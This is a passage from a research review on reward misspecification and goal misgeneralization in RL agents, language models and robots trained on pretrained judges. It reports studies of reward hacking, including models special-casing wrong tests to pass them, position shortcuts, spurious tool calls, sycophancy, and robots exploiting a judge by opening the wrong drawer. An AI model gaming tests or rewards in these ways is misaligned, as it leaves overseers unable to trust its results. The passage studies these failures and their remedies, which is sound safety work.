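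## If the reward is right, does the agent learn the right goal?

An agent trained on the true reward in effect has a perfect judge. Experiments with programmed rewards or checked labels therefore show the best that could be achieved by making the judge more accurate. In several of these experiments, agents still learned the wrong goal, and how often they did depended on what else was in the training data.

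### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, varying the share α of distinguishing levels and always using an exact reward. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

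The standard training method, domain randomization, draws every level at random from a fixed mixture. With it, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough, and in CoinRun, 2% greatly reduced the failure. The share needed evidently varies between environments, and 10% is a lot to expect from designers who haven't thought of the proxy and so have no reason to include levels that expose it.

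Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish at α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps, which fits the idea that more training shrinks the slack ε in Theorem 1. At lower values of α, longer training had diminishing returns. Domain randomization did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the alternative methods described below did after 200 million.

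The results also depended on how the maze was encoded for the agent. The agent observes a stack of grids of zeros and ones, with one grid marking the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish on six identical grids, which made it more conspicuous to the network. When they used only one, every method became fairly robust, even at small values of α, although the rewards and the proportion of distinguishing mazes were the same. The 1% threshold is therefore partly a result of the encoding, and a judge has no influence over how conspicuous a proxy is to the agent.

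### Choosing levels by regret

Instead of adding distinguishing levels by hand, designers can let the training procedure look for them. The expected regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return π gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. A procedure that trains mostly on high-regret levels will therefore select levels where the cheese is not in the corner for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese, and nobody has to know in advance which proxy goal the mouse has learned.

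The ideal version finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible mixtures of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training mixture. This holds because the agent can see the whole layout, so some policy is optimal in every level and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the deployment mixture. If the agent sees only part of the layout, there may be no policy that is optimal in every level, and the guarantee weakens.

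Practical methods only approximate this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two that store levels with high estimated regret and train on them. Prioritized level replay can reuse only levels that have come up in the training mixture. ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, so it produces many variants of a rare useful level. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods were robust at α = 1%, where domain randomization failed. ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three worlds at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. A variant whose edits could move the cheese prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0, because it created its own distinguishing levels.

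The exact values came from a program that solved each level, which is impossible for most real tasks. The practical estimate of regret is the highest return from any attempt at a level so far, minus the current average return. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was too low in the distinguishing levels because agents seldom achieved a high return in them. ACCEL with this estimate did worse in Keys and Chests than plain domain randomization.

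A level in which the agent scores badly is informative only if a better score is possible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues picked levels in Cheese in the Corner simply because the agent scored badly in them, mazes in which walls cut off the cheese came to make up about 80% of the store for most training mixtures. The agents failed to become competent even in ordinary mazes.

### What decides the goal when the reward does not?

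If the reward fits more than one goal, other features of training determine which goal the agent learns. Brown and Young designed their maze experiments to identify those features. In the main part of the study, each training maze contained a single object, such as a red cross, so the reward applied equally to reaching red things and reaching crosses. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, then retrained eight copies of each, every copy on a different second object, for a total of 108 agents. They then tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that these agents had never encountered.

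The reward had never asked the agents to choose between two objects, and they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score *V* for each agent, much like a chess rating, and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object an agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, these predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent. This is compatible with Mini and colleagues' finding that a mouse's choice varies with the layout, because each of these figures is an average over 100 mazes.

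Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses influenced the agents' choices most, and black, the colour of the walls, influenced them least. But one agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent also followed colour when it chose a yellow gem over a red line. The rule that networks prefer shape is therefore too simple to predict which proxy an agent will learn, although Brown and Young note that convolutional networks, the kind they used, are known to tend to prefer shape.

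Early goals persisted through retraining (see the previous section) and could also keep an agent from learning new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because going to red things already earned the reward in the second stage, so further training had little to correct. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

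Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It simulates how the value of each colour and shape changes during training, using 57 parameters shared by all the agents. On the full set of 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze, it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. Accuracy was 77.3% for a version that used only the last goal and 87.1% for one that ignored the order of the goals, so across the whole population, which goals an agent had trained on mattered more than their order. The study used one type of network, one kind of maze and one random seed per agent. Still, if wrong goals are this predictable, designers could use an agent's history to decide which proxies to test for.

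### Exact rewards and shortcuts in language models

Language models can pick up proxies from correct rewards in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option questions. In one version of the training set the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. The reward checked the format and the chosen letter, so it was correct on every example in both versions.

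The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. After training with the answer always at A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is close to guessing. After training on the shuffled version, it got about 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same biased training. A model can therefore learn the intended goal even when a correct reward fits two goals equally well. Size alone does not determine whether it will, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed.

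Some of the models that failed could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. A language-model judge found this in 66% of the model's test answers, while a stricter check for the correct final number found it in 19%, so the true frequency is uncertain. The bias towards A also carried over to other subjects. In one test prompt offering a choice between a harmful act and honest work, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This is only one prompt, but swapping the options shows that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

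Mishra and colleagues then continued training on shuffled questions for 200 steps. Some models recovered, but others, including two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, still chose A on roughly 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions. Like Brown and Young's maze results, this suggests that examples distinguishing the goal from the proxy work less well once the agent has learned the proxy.

A proxy can also affect how an agent works without changing most of its answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and the agent earned a reward of 1 when its final answer matched the reference. In each run, the researchers attached a cue to every factual question but to no maths problems. One cue was a tag that looked like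 a label from a web index. They then gave the agent new maths problems with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched the web.

With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 0.9% without the tag. This difference of 39.2 percentage points was the largest in the study. On the harder DeepMath problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. Adding a cue at test time never raised the search rate by more than 2 points for agents trained without one. The extra searches did not always change accuracy much. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, although another cue was associated with a drop of almost 12 points.

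Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding cues that suggest programming to the maths problems. These cues produced no comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. During training, the agent's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had hardly improved on maths. The researchers concluded that a cue becomes a shortcut to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well.

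The reverse test had changed the wording of the cue as well as the task, so a further test swapped the cues to separate the two effects. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches on maths by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that the cue's meaning matters too. Search cues on maths problems produced no Python habit, which is consistent with the competence explanation. But the evidence comes from one model and one pair of tasks, with one seed per run. It would be stronger if an agent that had mastered Python picked up the matching shortcut.

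In another set of runs, Yang and colleagues attached a cue to some maths problems as well. The cue in these runs was an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. The table gives the increase in searches on maths problems when the cue was present.

| Share of cued training questions that called for a search | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
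| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut survived even when a fifth of the cued questions were maths problems, whereas in Cheese in the Corner it was enough for a tenth of the levels to be distinguishing ones. One likely reason is that the two habits earned almost the same reward on the maths problems. An agent that searches needlessly, ignores the result and then solves the problem earns the same reward as one that never searches. If the designers regard needless searching as a failure in itself, the reward is arguably misspecified, since it leaves out something they care about.

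### Correct outcomes with unwanted reasoning

A 2025 coding experiment trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only on outcomes that the researchers had checked, then evaluated it on the same kind of problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating one input as a special case. The researchers counted such programs as reward hacking, here meaning that the model satisfies the tests without solving the task.

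1. They asked the model for solutions with a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests even by special-casing. About 28% of the solutions were hacks.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and used a language-model judge to remove the hacks. They also looked through many of the remaining solutions by hand, which left 146 honest ones.
3. They deleted the encouragement from the prompt and trained the model to reproduce the honest solutions, including the reasoning that came before the code.
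4. They measured how often the trained model hacked on new problems.

The model hacked significantly more than it had before training. When the researchers left the encouragement in the training prompt, hacking decreased. The reasoning in the training examples probably caused the increase. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. The model had learned to think about the tests without being asked, and on new problems this thinking apparently led to hacks more often.

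Commenters objected that the result is unsurprising, because training a model on text produced under a special prompt is known to make it behave as if the prompt were still there, and removing the finished hacks removes only part of the prompt's influence. This seems right, but it explains the effect rather than refuting it. One commenter also suggested that the filter might have kept mainly problems that are hard to hack. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this worry, since even a problem with many hacked solutions often yields an honest one.

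Some hacks may also have slipped past the judge. The researchers had found two or three by hand and removed them, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. A more serious gap is that they did not train a model on the code alone, so it is hard to tell whether the visible reasoning produced the effect or whether subtler patterns in the code contributed. When they trained other models on the same examples, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Every model hacked more than it did when trained with the original prompt.

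The researchers trained the model to imitate selected answers rather than using reinforcement learning, and they doubt that the same mechanism explains reward hacking in deployed models. Still, the experiment shows that training can reinforce reasoning the designers would not want, even when the judge is right about every final program.

### Why a more accurate judge is not enough

These results fit a simple argument. Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, behave identically in every training level. A judge can score only what it observes, so whatever reward *R* it implements,

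$$V^{R}(\pi_1;\theta)=V^{R}(\pi_2;\theta)\quad\text{for every training level }\theta$$

The reward does not favour either policy during training. Using a more accurate judge changes both returns by the same amount, even if π₁ seeks the cheese and π₂ seeks the corner.

When the policies differ in some training levels, the judge's accuracy matters, but the share of those levels, α, limits how much. With the imperfect judge from the previous section's example, the cheese-seeker's lead over the corner-seeker was 0.6α, or 0.006 at α = 1%. A perfect judge would raise the lead to 0.01, while keeping the imperfect judge and raising α to 10% would raise it to 0.06.

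*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result for agents that answer questions. No training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an agent that honestly reports its beliefs, even if all the training feedback is correct. The theorem does not imply that a dishonest agent is more likely than an honest one. The larger Qwen2.5 models show that training can produce the intended goal even when the reward does not favour it over other goals.

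### What a judge can add by scoring more situations

Critics of the argument can reasonably reject its assumption that the set of training environments is fixed. In practice, training is confined to a few environments because designers must program a reward for each kind of task. With a pretrained judge, they could train an agent in thousands of different scenes, including ones produced by generative models, without writing a reward for any of them. Each added variation may create a case where the intended goal and some proxy no longer coincide, even if nobody has thought of that proxy.

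Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues support this reply. It was enough for distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of training with random sampling, and often 1% or less with selection by regret. A procedure that could edit the relevant feature needed none at the start. A mediocre judge with broad training could also do better than an exact reward with narrow training. If the imperfect judge above makes it practical to raise α from 1% to 30%, the cheese-seeker's lead is 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the exact reward in the narrow set.

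A pretrained judge could do a lot to prevent goal misgeneralization, mainly by widening the range of training environments. Its success depends on its accuracy in the added environments, where we assume there is no programmed reward to check it against. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had exact rewards in all their levels, so their thresholds may be too optimistic for a judge that makes mistakes.

Selecting levels by regret could make those mistakes more harmful. Suppose the mouse cannot reach the cheese in one maze, but the judge wrongly reports success in 5% of attempts there. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is about 92%. The practical estimate of regret treats the highest return so far as the best possible return, so one false success would set that value to 1. The mouse's average reward would be about 0.05, so its estimated regret would be about 0.95, although its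 true regret is zero. The procedure would then keep selecting this maze, where the mouse can earn reward only through the judge's errors. Basing the estimate on repeated successes would be safer than basing it on the single best attempt.

The timing of broader training probably also matters. In experiments by Brown and Young and by Mishra and colleagues, early habits could survive later training that no longer favoured them. A designer who trains an agent narrowly and then uses a judge to broaden its experience may therefore benefit less than one who starts with varied environments.

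A judge can also score the steps an agent takes on the way to its answer. Yang and colleagues tried this by having a language model, GPT-5 Nano, decide whether each tool call was necessary. The agent lost 0.5 for every call that the judge considered unnecessary:

$$r^{\text{total}}=r^{\text{task}}-0.5\times(\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

With this penalty, agents that had search cues in training searched on at most 0.3% of cued maths problems. Their accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index tag was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty. The penalty means that two policies that give the same answers can earn different rewards, so the judge can discourage a habit that a reward for answers alone would not penalise.

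How the penalty removed the shortcut is less clear. Every cued training question in these runs was factual, so the agent never lost reward for searching on a cued maths problem. It could lose reward for searching on uncued maths problems, or on factual questions that, according to the judge, a competent model could answer from memory. Penalties on those factual questions would have directly weakened the link between cue and search, but either kind of penalty could have made the agent less likely to search in general. The comparison on maths problems cannot separate these explanations, because searching is of little use there. A test on factual questions that need a search would help.

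Scoring the steps works only if the proxy shows in them during training. If one of the multiple-choice models that learned to choose A reasons badly and picks A, a judge that reads the reasoning can penalize it even though the answer is right. But if the model works out the correct number and then picks A by habit, its transcript looks the same as that of a model that picked A because the number was listed there. The judge would have nothing to penalize until a training question put the right answer under another letter.

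## What happens when a pretrained judge supplies the training reward?

When a pretrained judge supplies the reward, the agent can also learn a wrong goal from the judge's mistakes. There is good evidence that a more accurate judge usually trains a better agent. *RoboReward* trained policies on three simulated robot tasks, using rewards from judges of varying accuracy. The judges' accuracy on held-out episodes correlated with the policies' final performance at *r* = 0.83. The researchers also trained a real robot arm, which initially moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of 20 trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Training with rewards from a person raised these success rates to 75% and 90%. Rewards from the researchers' own judge, RoboReward-8B, raised them to 50% and 80%, and rewards from a less accurate judge, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, raised them to 10% and 45%.

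The runs with a person's rewards work much like the true-reward twins described earlier, although the person gave 0 or 1 and the judges gave scores from 1 to 5. But a success rate leaves out what the robot does when it fails, and a judge's mistakes can show up in that behaviour.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* also recorded the failures. In its main task, a simulated robot is told to open the middle drawer of a chest whose upper drawer is already partly open. After each episode, the researchers used the simulator's state to sort the outcome into three classes. It is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Anything else is an "other failure", and in most of these the robot makes little progress.

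The robot used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a short series of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations alone. The researchers then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 episodes, with the frozen judge Robometer supplying the reward. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built this judge on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Robometer receives eight frames of an episode and the instruction, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the task being complete in the last frame.

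For the twin runs, the researchers replaced this probability with the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer was open at the end of the episode, as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are given once, at the end of the episode. The table gives changes in percentage points over 512 test episodes per policy. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of its episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

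| Reward in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% interval for the last figure is ±3.6 points, so the true reward left wrong-object failures about unchanged. All five Robometer runs increased them, by between 9.2 and 13.5 points. The researchers later added three more runs with each reward. Over all eight pairs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward, with an interval of ±3.3.

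Most of the new wrong-object failures replaced other kinds of failure rather than successes. In a second study with another drawer layout, the researchers compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Across five runs, 189 "other failures" and 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, while 302 "other failures" turned into successes. The policy in this study had already trained on rewards from both judges, so it was a less clean starting point than the policy in the first study.

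The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 10.0% after training on the true reward and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the true reward and to 17.5% with Robometer.

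These experiments isolate the first of the four explanations, a wrong reward in training. The policies differ only in their reward, and the researchers tested them in simulation on their training layout, so there was no new environment where a proxy goal could lead to different behaviour from the intended one. The policies also scored well on their training reward. Robometer's average score rose by 0.137, which fits Langosco and colleagues' rule that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well.

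### Why the usual checks pass

People who train a robot on a judge's reward often check that the judge can tell successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often as training goes on, and both are true here.

A common measure for the first check is AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a random success above a random failure. On the initial policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, however, it was 0.539, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is high because most failures are easy to recognise. Let *S*, *W* and *N* stand for successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and let λ be the share of failures that involve the wrong object. A random failure comes from *W* with probability λ and from *N* otherwise, so

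$$A_{S,\,\text{all failures}}=\lambda A_{S,W}+(1-\lambda)A_{S,N}$$

The initial policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ, the wrong-object share of failures, is about 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 gives the reported overall AUROC of 0.850. A judge that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still get about 0.76 overall if it matched Robometer on the other failures. The second drawer study had a similar result, with an overall AUROC of 0.813 even though Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not.

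The mistake seems to come from how the judge uses the instruction. When the researchers rescored the same recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer clearly responds to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to episodes where the robot opened the middle drawer, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.60 for the top one. It apparently recognises drawer-opening but not which drawer the instruction specifies.

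Liang and colleagues had noticed this weakness in RoboReward, a rival judge. Training a real robot with Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward raised it only to 55%. They attributed RoboReward's lower result to it often giving full reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. They had trained Robometer to give no reward when a video shows a different task from the one in the instruction. But two tasks drawn from a million recordings usually differ in much more than which drawer the robot opens.

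*CriticHack* recommends training judges on harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. This is sensible, but it may take many examples. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake with the drawers even though its training set contained successful videos relabelled with instructions the robot had not carried out.

### Which behaviour becomes more common

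The second check passes because training on a judge's reward can raise the frequency of both an outcome the designers want and one they don't. A short calculation shows when this happens.

Write π~0~(τ) for the probability that the initial policy produces an episode τ, and *r*(τ) for the judge's score. Suppose training looks for a policy π that scores well without moving too far from the initial one:

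$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

KL is a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away from the initial policy, so a large β means weak optimization. Now define a reweighted policy, in which each episode's probability grows exponentially with its score:

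$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives *r* = β log(π~β~/π~0~) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π~β~. The reweighted policy is therefore the best one. Adding up the episodes in an outcome class *c*, such as "opened the wrong drawer", gives the new share of that class:

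$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

When β is large, *e*^*r*/β^ is approximately 1 + *r*/β, and the formula simplifies to

$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right]$$

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all episodes, even if it does not score higher than success.

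The table uses the drawer task as an example, with rounded figures for the initial policy. For simplicity, it gives every episode the average score of its class, so the average score over all episodes is about 0.32. In the last column, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else.

| Outcome | Initial share | Judge's score | New share, β = 1 | New share, β = 0.5 | New share with true reward, β = 1 |
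|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 23% | 29% | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 59% | 48% | 53% |

With the judge's reward, opening the wrong drawer scores slightly below success but far above the average, so both become more common and the other failures become rarer. With the true reward, opening the wrong drawer scores below the average and becomes rarer.

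Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same reweighting to explain why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with initial share *p*, their result for weak optimization amounts to

$$\text{change in share}\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{present}}-\bar r_{\text{absent}}\bigr)$$

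where the two terms in brackets are the average rewards with and without the behaviour. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) means that a flaw in the reward has little effect on behaviour that the initial policy almost never produces. A judge could love the sight of an open upper drawer, but reweighting can't increase what is not there to begin with.

Real fine-tuning can also create new behaviour, so the rule describes it only approximately. In *CriticHack*, the researchers reweighted the initial policy's 512 episodes until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over all eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2 points.

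Strong optimization favours the outcome with the very highest scores. Of the 16 episodes that Robometer scored highest in the second drawer study, 13 were wrong-object failures. The researchers also tested restricted training, in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences as starting points for its movements. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same procedure with the true reward reached 54 successes. The second check would have caught the problem in this run, because successes fell.

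### Predicting the wrong cube

The researchers had fitted their explanation to a result after the fact, so they tested it on a second task. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. This meant the policy stacked the decoy instead of the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes rather than between the decoy's score and the overall average.

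When the decoy was almost the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Before training, the researchers predicted the outcome for each of three arrangements.

- If the target is in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, training will make the robot stack the decoy more often.
- If the two cubes change places, it will not.
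- If the target is in the first position but half of the training episodes use a blue decoy, it will not. Robometer distinguishes blue from red better, and since the policy makes one choice of position for both decoys, the combined reward favours the target's position.

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, the share of episodes in which the robot stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, while training on the true reward eliminated these errors. In the other two, that share fell from 18% to zero under Robometer, and the success rate rose above 80%.

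The third arrangement is a small example of broader training under a fixed judge. Adding blue decoys also stopped the robot from stacking the near-red one, although the judge's preference in those episodes had not changed. The wider mixture helped because it changed which position earned more reward overall, and a different mixture could just as well have made the other position earn more.

*CriticHack* identifies the reward as the cause of the wrong-object failures, but it does not test for goal misgeneralization, because each trained policy was tested only on the arrangement it had trained on. A robot trained with the target always in the second position could have learned to take whatever cube is there and still passed the test, even if it was trained on the true reward. A test for goal misgeneralization would use the true reward throughout, train some policies on a narrow set of arrangements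 and others on a broad set, and then swap the cubes.

### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's episodes, it also gives a check that designers can run before training.

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using the simulator or a person watching the videos.
3. Score every episode with the judge.
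4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. On the drawer task these are all episodes, and in stacking they are the episodes in which the robot stacks the target.

If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. This check was right in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled episodes, while one training run uses 5,040. It would also have worked on the physical robot, where Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials.

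For the drawer task, comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with the overall average would be a better check than comparing wrong-object failures with successes. In the restricted form of training, the difference between the two averages had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures. The AUROC between wrong-object failures and successes had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change.

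The check only covers wrong outcomes that someone has already thought of and labelled. Opening a neighbouring drawer is an obvious one, but if the judge also overrates a failure nobody has thought of, that failure stays hidden among the "other failures".

### Repairing the reward

When the check fails, training more gently only slows the problem. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training and by 3.8 points after 40. The researchers also tried subtracting an episode's score under "open the top drawer" from its score under the correct instruction. This made the problem worse, because Robometer gives high scores to an open middle drawer under either instruction.

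Their repair changes the pictures instead. After each episode, a program loads the simulator's saved states, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, and renders the frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer when told to open a different one, the judge receives pictures in which the upper drawer hasn't moved. On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes barely changed. The check then predicted that training would no longer make wrong-object failures more common.

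Training results confirmed this. On the drawer task, the repaired reward increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about as much as the true reward did. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, the robot stopped stacking the decoy and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the original Robometer reward.

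In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit comes from the reset. A second control gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, success fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 episodes, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it requires a simulator whose state can be edited and designers who know which objects the instruction names. It removes only the reward for moving the wrong object, so a robot that damages the right drawer while opening it would score as before. If the simulator can identify the named object and track its position, designers could often program the true reward directly. The repair seems most useful for tasks where objects are easy to track but success is hard to define.

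### When judged reward rises and success never comes

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simpler failure than that of the drawer robot, which did get better at its task. A simulated robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the researchers asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whether the robot had completed the task, and used its yes-or-no answer as the reward. Over five training runs, the judged reward increased, but the robot never completed the task.

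The judge's verdicts on demonstrations suggest why. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three expert demonstrations into clips ending at different moments and compared the judge's verdicts with the true outcomes. The judge labelled as successful only 0.6% of the clips that ended with the nut in place, but 5.3% of those that ended before the task was finished. Its sensitivity and specificity add to 0.95, which is below 1, so training on its verdicts favours the wrong behaviour. The clips came from an expert, not the robot in training, so they give only a rough idea of the rewards the robot received. Judging every step probably made things worse, because the robot could collect the reward repeatedly once it found a pose that the judge wrongly labelled successful.

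This is a clear case of a wrong reward. The robot failed in its training environment, so poor generalization cannot explain the failure, and the rising reward shows that the training algorithm was working. There is no otherwise identical run with a true reward at every step. In the main experiments, however, the same algorithm reached success rates of roughly 60–80% on this and similar tasks when given the true reward at the end of each episode, so the task was learnable. Unlike the drawer failure, this one is easy to notice by measuring true success during training.

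Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps those that reduce the judge's mistakes on a few demonstrations. It weights false successes about 100 times as heavily as missed ones. With the best wording for the nut task, the judge no longer reported false successes on the demonstrations, though it still recognised only 14.9% of the true ones. Across four tasks in the same simulator, the rewritten instructions improved the robot's success rate by up to 40%.

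A judge that misses most successes can therefore still be useful for training if it rarely rewards failures. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar asymmetry in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent did worse with simulated judges that sometimes rewarded uncompleted instructions than with no reward for instructions at all, which is equivalent to a judge that misses every success.

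Some of the new wordings seem to rely on details specific to the demonstrations. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because it looks red to the model when the gripper holds it. Another requires a small green dot near the spout of a coffee machine. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions could fail if the visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training.

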